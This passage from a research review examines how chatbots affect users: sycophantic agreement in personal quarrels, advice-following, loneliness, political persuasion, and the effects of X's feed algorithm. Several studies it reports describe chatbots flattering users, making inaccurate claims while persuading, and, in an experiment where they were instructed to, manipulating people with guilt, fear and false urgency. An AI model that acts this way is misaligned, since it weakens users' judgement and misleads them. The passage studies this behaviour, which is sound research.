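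The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery. The models had to answer with a bare verdict, and random verdicts would have cleared the writer in 50% of cases, so 51% might reflect poor judgement as much as flattery. Approval of harmful statements ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for a DeepSeek model, which suggests that developers have some control over it. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the figures may not describe current chatbots.

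### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether this kind of agreement changes how people see their own disputes, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

In the first two experiments, each participant imagined having written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, a man had told his family about his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with Reddit users that the writer was in the wrong. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as justified for a randomly chosen half of the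 group and as unjustified for the rest.

The table compares people who got agreement with people who got disagreement, on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | up 62% (2.04 points) | down 28% (1.45 points) |
| Imagined quarrel, adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | up 43% (1.53 points) | down 21% (1.03 points) |
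| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | up 25% (1.04 points) | down 10% (0.49 points) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them. These results are also the most relevant, since few people consult a chatbot about other people's quarrels. Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

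A neutral tone didn't weaken the effect on people's judgement. People trusted the same advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Those who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly affected. One reason for the effect may be that agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Even so, people rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and those who chatted with the agreeable version were 13% more willing to use it again. A developer who trains a chatbot on user approval would therefore reward the replies that left people less willing to apologise.

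### What the experiments leave out

Everyone in these experiments heard either that they were right or that they were wrong, with no comparison group that got a neutral reply or thought about the quarrel alone. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. They also checked that ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 would have sided with users about as often as their agreeable version did. A typical chatbot of the time therefore probably left people surer of themselves than a critical one would have. But the experiments don't show that Ruth would be more ready to apologise if she had never asked a chatbot.

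In the live experiment, nobody knew who was right in each quarrel. Cheng and colleagues had deliberately asked for quarrels in which either side might have a reasonable case, such as one over leaving a sibling out of a small party. The critical chatbot condemned everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong. Someone who always apologises first, even when not at fault, might benefit from being less willing to apologise. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a chatbot can change how people judge their own conduct, in either direction, than that agreement makes those judgements less accurate.

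The researchers also measured what people thought and intended within minutes of the conversation. Ruth might feel entirely in the right just after the chat and still apologise when she sees her husband at supper. The messages are a little closer to conduct than the ratings, but participants wrote them to characters in a story, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were right or wrong.

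Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, went further in Stanford University's (2026) account of the study, saying that sycophancy makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". One conversation about one quarrel can't establish such a change in character. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that a lasting change might come about through "norm leakage", in which people acquire habits with an instant, compliant chatbot and then carry them over to other people. A man who gets used to giving a chatbot orders without saying please or thank you might start speaking to his wife that way. This is a proposal, and the evidence they cite so far concerns short-term effects on people's judgements.

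### Compared with whom?

To call a chatbot too agreeable, we need a standard for how agreeable it should be. For the disputes, Cheng and colleagues used Reddit's verdict, taken from the top comment. Reddit users hear only one side, and they lose nothing by being harsh. Their verdicts are also debatable. In another of the four imagined quarrels, a woman with very rich in-laws bought her cousin's fourteen-year-old daughter a Cartier ring and a designer handbag, the same presents she gave her own daughter. The girl's mother felt humiliated. The top comment blamed the woman, but plenty of thoughtful people would call her generous and a bit careless.

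Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised this problem in a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. As Simanaitis (2026) reports in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng pointed out that people flatter one another too, and that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to ordinary conversation. Meng also thought a less agreeable chatbot might seem less kind, and so put off people it could have helped.

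In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human standard is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose the judgement of strangers with no stake in the dispute because many users expect neutrality from a chatbot. The results also held when they used judgements from paid online workers. They agree that nobody yet knows how chatbots compare with people close to the user.

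For Ruth, that is probably the most important comparison. If she hadn't asked the chatbot, she would have rung her sister, who would very likely have taken her side. But her sister has met the husband, remembers last year's quarrel, and will have to spend Christmas with them both. She also isn't available at midnight five nights a week. So even if a chatbot is no more flattering than a loyal sister, it could have more influence because it is always available.

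### Whether people act on the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what people do. The researchers work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, though some also had ties to Limbic AI, a mental-health company. They recruited 2,302 people, representative of the British population, to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed their hobbies.

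Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Some people in the hobby group may have picked up a useful tip, and others may have said yes to be agreeable, so the 16-point difference is a better guide to what an advice session adds than the 75.6% figure. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. The share who said they followed the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the chatbot had personal information about the user.

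The advice did not leave people better off than chatting about hobbies did. Discussing a problem lowered wellbeing for a while, which is unsurprising because problems are less pleasant to talk about than hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups did not differ, though people whose chatbot had more information about them reported higher wellbeing than the others.

The advice may still have helped. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether both conversations helped equally or neither helped. Twenty minutes is also very little time to change someone's life. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies, about 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, so the results apply to fairly safe advice. The trial mainly makes the findings about quarrels more worrying. If most people act on what a chatbot suggests, advising Ruth to wait for her husband to apologise first could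 well affect what happens at home.

### Feeling better afterwards

Conversations with a chatbot can cheer people up. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who talked to GPT-4 with 193 who wrote journal entries on the same topics, including gratitude, guilt and depression. Afterwards, everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Three of the seven members of the Yale-led team worked at Google DeepMind, which develops chatbots.

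People were happier after the chatbot conversations than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, and the advantage was largest for the unhappy topics. The researchers used a language model to score how positive each message was, and found that the chatbot tended to match the user's mood while staying somewhat more cheerful. When the topic was gloomy, users gradually moved towards the chatbot's tone. A good friend often does much the same, but we would expect roughly the same from a flatterer, so we can't tell from this evidence whether people felt better because they had understood something or because they had heard something nice.

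The comparison with journaling also favours the chatbot, because journal writers spent only about a minute on each topic and wrote around 12 words, much less than a typical diary entry. Heffner and colleagues acknowledge that journaling usually takes a long time to help. They also appear to have recruited the two groups separately, and the chatbot users were on average nearly eight years older. However, the result held after they adjusted for age, sex, education and depression, and the two groups' first messages were very similar. The boost to mood is therefore probably real, but the researchers measured it only at the end of each conversation.

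*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a similar benefit over a week. People felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot, and on most days they felt less lonely afterwards than a control group did. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, probably because of the study's design, so comparing the chatbot users only with their own earlier scores would exaggerate the benefit.

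The best favourable evidence over a longer period comes from a trial of an app called Flourish. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 486 students at three American institutions for six weeks. They gave the app to a random group and put the others on a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks how the student is feeling, then suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment, going for a walk or having a proper conversation with a friend.

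By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness had fallen faster, and they reported a stronger sense of belonging. Their scores on a flourishing questionnaire held steady, while the other students' scores fell slightly. The app had no clear effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress, and most of the gains were small.

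Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. They disclose this and registered the trial in advance, but they still had a strong interest in the result. Students on the waiting list also knew they were getting nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from feeling looked after or from wanting to give the hoped-for answer. Cachia and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. A fairer test would give the comparison group an app with the same activities but no chatbot.

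Even so, the trial gives some support to the view that design matters. Flourish was built to direct people back to their friends, and students used it for only 5 to 20 minutes a week. An app designed to act as a friend for hours a day might not have the same effect.

### Months of company

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on ordinary ChatGPT. Seven of the researchers were at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or about anything they liked.

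On average, people ended the month very slightly less lonely but also socialised very slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays or the weather could have caused both changes, since everyone in the study had a chatbot.

The differences between the versions were also tiny. People who used the voice versions were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, but this advantage faded among heavy users. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked. These results are less reliable than a simple comparison of randomly assigned groups, because the analysis adjusts for how long people used the chatbot, which was itself affected by the version they used.

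The result that got the most attention was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. They also socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose boyfriend leaves her in the second week may well become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

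In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at first tended to use them more for companionship a year later, including some who had not started using them for that reason. Those who were still heavily involved reported lower wellbeing and less time with other people in person.

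The paper's explanation is that chatbots take up time people would have spent with one another. Its own estimates suggest that this accounts for very little. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying these gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

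0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

The remaining link between chatbot use and wellbeing was about 0.06, which could be due to chance. On these figures, reduced contact explained a quarter to a third of the lower wellbeing, although the paper's summary calls it the main explanation.

The order of events is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, when they also asked about current chatbot use and wellbeing. A man who moves to a new city may see fewer people, feel worse and then turn to Character.AI, and his survey answers would look the same as if his chatbot use had come first. How much people used the chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later.

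The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website where they were recruited. Happier people and heavier users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this as well as they could, but they can't know what those people would have said. The study makes displacement plausible but gives no good reason to think its average effect is large.

### Why comfort now can mean loneliness later

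The hopeful and the worrying findings could both be right. Suppose Tom, the retired surveyor, starts talking to a companion app in the evenings. His loneliness is usually 50 on a scale of 100 beforehand, and an hour with the app lowers it to 40. Over the next year he stops ringing his brother and drops out of the pub quiz. Now he starts each evening at 65, and the app lowers this to 55. A researcher who measured him before and after each session would find a 10-point benefit every night, although Tom is now lonelier after using the app than he used to be before it.

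The opposite could happen too. If the app nagged him into going back to the quiz, he might start most evenings at 30 and get only a couple of points of relief from talking to it. Judged by the relief per session, the app would seem to have stopped working.

Loneliness and guilt are unpleasant but can be useful, because loneliness helps prompt people to call someone and guilt helps prompt them to apologize. A chatbot that relieves the feeling may remove the reason to act on it. This is probably the best argument for expecting agreeable chatbots to harm relationships even when every conversation leaves the user feeling better. The month-long British experiment on AI companionship suggests a similar risk, because people came to want more AI companionship even as the warm chatbots lost much of their appeal.

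But these feelings can also be out of proportion, or strong enough to stop people from acting. Someone who is ashamed of being lonely may need to feel a little better before she can face a room full of strangers. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions in which people explained why they took their troubles to chatbots. They liked being able to talk at any hour without being judged or burdening a friend, and some used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations. Practising an apology on the chatbot helps both Ruth and her husband if she then apologises to him, but he gains nothing if practising makes her feel so much better that she never does.

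To find out which is more common, researchers would have to follow what people do after they close the app, for much longer than six weeks, and compare them with similar people who don't use a chatbot. They would also need to include teenagers, because these studies tested adults, who had mostly learned to make friends and apologise before they had a chatbot. And they would need to ask the other people involved, since Ruth may report that the quarrel is over but her husband may not agree.

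## Are users becoming easier to manipulate?

If a chatbot can make Ruth surer that she was right in a quarrel, it can probably also influence what she buys and how she votes. Researchers have tested this kind of influence on tens of thousands of people, and some of the effects are large. But being persuaded once doesn't show that a person has become easier to manipulate, because the chatbot may just be good at persuading people.

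Suppose a salesman makes Ruth ten misleading offers in January and she falls for two. In June a chatbot makes her ten more, and she falls for four. She may have become less careful, or the chatbot may be better at selling. To find out whether Ruth has changed, we would have to test her against an equally skilled persuader both times. Most experiments test each person only once, so they measure how persuasive chatbots are, not whether people's resistance is falling.

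### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Suppose a company sets up a chatbot to sell Ruth a sleep supplement. The chatbot is using rational persuasion if it tells her who is selling the supplement, describes a trial in which it helped people who sleep as badly as she does, and leaves her to think it over. It is manipulating her if it says that her children deserve a mother who isn't always exhausted and that she must decide tonight, because guilt and hurry get in the way of her reasoning. Deception is a kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, for example by telling her that her doctor recommends the supplement when he has never heard of it.

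Real cases are often harder to classify. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one was neutral, one appealed to values that favour spending less and one to values that favour spending more. People's preferences moved in the direction of the framing, though more than half of the liberals who talked to the pro-spending chatbot became more committed to their original view. Wise and colleagues treat the value-based framing as a form of manipulation, but someone who cares about thrift might reasonably want to hear why a policy is thrifty. This was a small study of one issue, and about a third of the people recruited didn't finish it.

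### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive of the standard models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points further than a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

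The researchers also compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. But that information was limited to the person's opinion on the issue, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A chatbot that Ruth has talked to for a year about her marriage, knees and money worries has far more information about her, and the experiments don't show what it could do with that.

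*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, people were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if the chatbot had argued for that candidate rather than the opponent. The difference was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. These figures compare groups whose chatbots argued for opposing candidates, so a single conversation had a smaller effect. For example, support for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 points among people whose chatbot argued for her.

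Facts seemed to matter here too, though less consistently. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid them. Avoiding facts made no clear difference to how people said they would vote when the chatbot argued for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either Polish candidate. Removing personalisation in Poland made no clear difference either. As Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so people might respond differently in a real campaign.

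A later experiment helps to distinguish a persuader's skill from an audience's gullibility. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters and limited one version of the AI to replies of about 51 words, sent after about a minute and a half. This version had no advantage over the coached debaters. Audiences were no more gullible when the AI wrote quickly and at length, but it could give them far more material.

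### More claims than anyone can check

The information that made chatbots persuasive was often wrong. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims accurate overall. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

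The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, which is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, which is about one.

The false claims may not be why people were persuaded, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the Science and Nature papers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Perhaps a model that has to produce 22 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones and starts producing false ones.

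It is hard to say whether this counts as manipulation. Supplying evidence is normally the best way to persuade someone, and a model that gets a fact wrong may not be deceiving anyone deliberately. But rational persuasion should give people a chance to examine the evidence, and nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes. If Ruth gives in because she can't think of an answer to any of them, her reasoning has played very little part in her decision, even if every claim was true.

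### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people would choose to do for nine minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which 3,160 people first used a chatbot for four weeks, long enough to get used to it and perhaps trust it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that secretly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.

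The secret campaign moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some of those who had used the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation in which it argued openly about basic income. This moved their views by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. This is fairly reassuring about hidden political persuasion, but it doesn't show that people resisted the hidden arguments. The chatbot had to wait for an opening, and many users may have given it few. A company selling supplements would get more openings from someone who asks the chatbot about her sleep every night.

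Disclosure also gives people some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when its intention to persuade was disclosed. The election experiments suggest that this protection is only partial, since the chatbot changed some participants' minds even though they knew what it was trying to do.

### Manipulative tactics that often fail

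The Google DeepMind study is the most direct test of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and asked each to make a decision about public policy, investments or health supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to steer them towards one option. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency with half of these people, and not to deceive the other half or invent facts.

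Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions, for instance by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus. The petitions and charities were invented, but participants didn't know that until the end.

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the conversations about public policy. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet with or without the instructions, the model was about equally good at changing people's opinions and getting them to act. On other subjects, the instructions sometimes increased its influence, making people more likely to strengthen an existing belief about investments and to switch supplements. So using manipulative tactics more often doesn't reliably give a model more influence, and a developer who counts only manipulative replies could misjudge how much influence it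 has.

Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged another group. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made.

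Results also varied widely by subject and country. The model had the most influence on investment decisions and the least on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A chatbot that seems harmless when tested on British voters might therefore be effective at selling investments in India.

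The study gives some reason to think people can sometimes resist crude pressure. But it counted any change towards the model's goal as a success, so it can't distinguish people who gave in to guilt from those who were persuaded by a good argument. The researchers were also testing their own company's model, and each participant had only one conversation.

### The same power used to correct beliefs

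Being open to persuasion is often good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A chatbot then answered their reasons with evidence. As Rani and colleagues recount, belief in the theories fell by 22%, and the reduction lasted. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counterevidence. This looks like rational persuasion, since people changed their minds only when they got relevant evidence.

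Rani and colleagues used a version of this method in their study of fake news. People changed their answer in 81% of conversations about news items they had first misjudged, and kept it in nearly 99% of conversations about items they had judged correctly. These results don't show that people could tell good arguments from bad ones, because the chatbot always argued for the right answer.

Someone could use the same technique to spread false beliefs. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues cites an experiment in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. We can't judge how manipulable people are just by counting how often they change their minds, because people also change their minds when they learn.

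### Comparing chatbots with citizens who deliberate

Knowing what people would think if they had considered an issue properly would help us judge whether a chatbot influences them for the better. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) estimates this from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then give their opinions again.

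Hewitt and colleagues chose this standard because people can accept that a procedure is fair without agreeing on which policies are best. Participants also learn relevant facts and meet people who disagree with them. If they change their minds, it is mostly because they heard reasons they find convincing, so the process respects their autonomy.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and rules for chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading models. Three quarters of them discussed some of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The models had instructions to act as discussion partners, not to persuade.

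For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after a chatbot conversation with the average change in the earlier poll. Where deliberation had made people more favourable to a proposal, chatbots tended to do so too. This pattern appeared for both American political issues and rules about chatbots, but not among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although users enjoyed some much more than others.

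But the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 for the political issues and 0.10 for the rules about chatbots, whereas deliberation had lowered it by 0.13. The rise was not significantly greater than in the group that talked about travel, so answering the same questions twice may explain some of it. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed after people talked to chatbots, though it had shrunk by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls.

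Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be responsible, though they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that a chatbot conversation involves only one citizen. In a deliberative poll, a retired miner may have to explain to a student what closing the pit did to his town, and she may have to answer him.

The match with deliberation is encouraging about ordinary chatbots, but it covers only people's final views, not how they reached them. A chatbot could use guilt and invented statistics to push everyone towards the conclusions of a deliberative poll and still score well on this comparison. Hewitt and colleagues accept that different processes can produce similar results, and advise developers not to train models to match the polls. They add that a chatbot might sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by mentioning a fact the organisers left out.

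### Testing the same people again

To find out whether using AI makes people easier to manipulate, researchers would need to test the same people's resistance to manipulation repeatedly, with and without AI use. They could let a randomly chosen group use chatbots as they liked for six months and pay another group not to use them. At the start and end, everyone would hear short arguments on unfamiliar subjects, half of them sound and half manipulative.

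Suppose that at the start, sound arguments move both groups by 12 points and manipulative ones by 6, and that the group without AI stays the same. The AI users might end up in any of these positions (the numbers are invented):

| Change in AI users | Moved by sound arguments | Moved by manipulative arguments |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 6 |
| More trusting of everything | 16 | 10 |
| Easier to manipulate only | 12 | 10 |
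| Better at judging arguments | 14 | 4 |

An experiment that used only manipulative arguments couldn't distinguish the second row from the third. People have become easier to manipulate in both rows, but in the second they have also become easier to teach. The researchers should use a human persuader as well as a chatbot, because someone who has come to treat a chatbot as an authority may be as wary of salesmen as ever.

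Nobody appears to have published a study like this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It followed people through five short conversations in a single session. In one experiment, 420 students answered questions about science and logic, then got advice on five of them. About half discussed the questions with a chatbot, and the others saw only a one-line hint. For the last question, the researchers picked one that the student had answered correctly and very confidently, and had the AI argue for the wrong answer.

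This is how often the chatbot talked students out of the right answer:

| The chatbot's first four answers | Students learned the right answer each time | Students never learned it |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students could see the chatbot's track record, they trusted it much less if it had been wrong. Without that information, they found a chatbot that had been wrong four times about as convincing as one that had been right four times, and the 10-point difference between the two could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues think trust in chatbots starts high and falls only when people see errors. This is worrying because people rarely find out quickly whether advice about a career or a marriage was right.

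A good record may also make a chatbot more dangerous when it goes wrong. It was sensible for the students to trust a source that had been right four times. But if a company later changes a chatbot that Ruth has relied on for a year, her well-founded trust could make it easier for the company to mislead her, though not necessarily for anyone else to.

Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success, and people who said they enjoy thinking hard resisted best. If relying on AI makes people less willing to think for themselves, it might also make them easier to manipulate. This hypothesis is reasonable, but each step needs its own evidence, and people who enjoy thinking may resist better for other reasons.

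The month-long study by Rani and colleagues covers a longer period, but it measured how well people detected fake news, not how well they resisted persuasion. After people used the chatbot, their unaided accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks on fake items but hardly changed on real ones. People who were becoming more gullible would show this pattern, but the study had no comparison group, so the chatbot may not have caused it. People also agreed with the chatbot more often as the weeks went by, which was sensible because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong.

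A better study would have to last longer and use the same persuader throughout. Commercial chatbots are poorly suited to this. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first experiment, but OpenAI had withdrawn it by the fourth, so they had to switch to GPT-5. Researchers who want to compare people's resistance in January and June would do better to keep their own copy of a downloadable model or use a fixed set of written arguments.

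## Do feeds and chatbots push people apart?

Persuasion can bring people together or drive them apart. Suppose Ruth and her brother vote for different parties. If a chatbot moves them both towards the same view of basic income, they will have less to argue about, but if it agrees with what each already thinks, they may have more.

Affective and issue polarisation can change separately, so researchers measure them in different ways. They usually measure affective polarisation by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. If Ruth gives her own party 70 and her brother's party 22, the gap is 48 degrees. To measure issue polarisation, they compare people's positions on policies such as taxes or immigration.

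### Switching the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recount the result in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Users saw a substantially different mix of political posts and used the platforms less, but the academics detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. This seemed to be good evidence that ranking algorithms don't divide people.

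Gauthier and colleagues tested whether switching a feed's ranking algorithm on has a different effect from switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm off in the first group and on in the second.

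Switching on the ranked feed moved people's views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching off the ranked feed changed none of these views.

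Affective polarisation did not change in either direction, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. People apparently changed their views of the Trump investigations without feeling any colder towards the other party.

The effect on issue polarisation is less clear. The results suggest that Republicans and independents moved to the right while Democrats mostly did not, which would widen the gap between the parties, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

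### What stays behind

The researchers attribute the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off to people continuing to follow accounts they found through it. X's ranked feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological feed (27.3% against 21.5%) and far fewer by news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). It favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones, and people who had just switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists.

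A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so it also changes when the ranked feed leads someone to follow new accounts. If a man switches to the ranked feed in July and follows a conservative activist he finds there, her posts will still appear after he switches back in September. Gauthier and colleagues found this pattern in people's chronological feeds at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among people who had switched to the ranked feed than among those who hadn't.

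Someone who has used a ranked feed for years will already follow many such accounts, so turning the ranking off has much less effect than turning it on did. The 2020 Facebook experiment measured what happened when people lost an algorithm that had been choosing their posts for years. It could have found no effect even if the algorithm had shaped their opinions long before.

The Facebook result is therefore only weak evidence that ranking never affected people's views on issues. But it isn't evidence that ranking did affect them, since Facebook and X promoted different things, and X's effect depended on what its algorithm favoured in 2023. The Facebook result is more convincing for affective polarisation, because neither switch on X changed that either.

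The explanation fits some other findings. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who left Facebook entirely for a 2018 experiment became less polarised. Leaving removes the followed accounts along with the ranking, but it also removes everything else on Facebook. Also, the people who started on X's chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They were older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control. A better test would switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people.

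### Feeds with fewer hostile posts

X's ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which kinds of post matter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's exposure to only one kind. They used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign.

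A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as polarising if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about 11% of what people saw. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another for a week. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds did not change.

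People who saw fewer polarising posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, while those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the results of the two experiments are consistent, and most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

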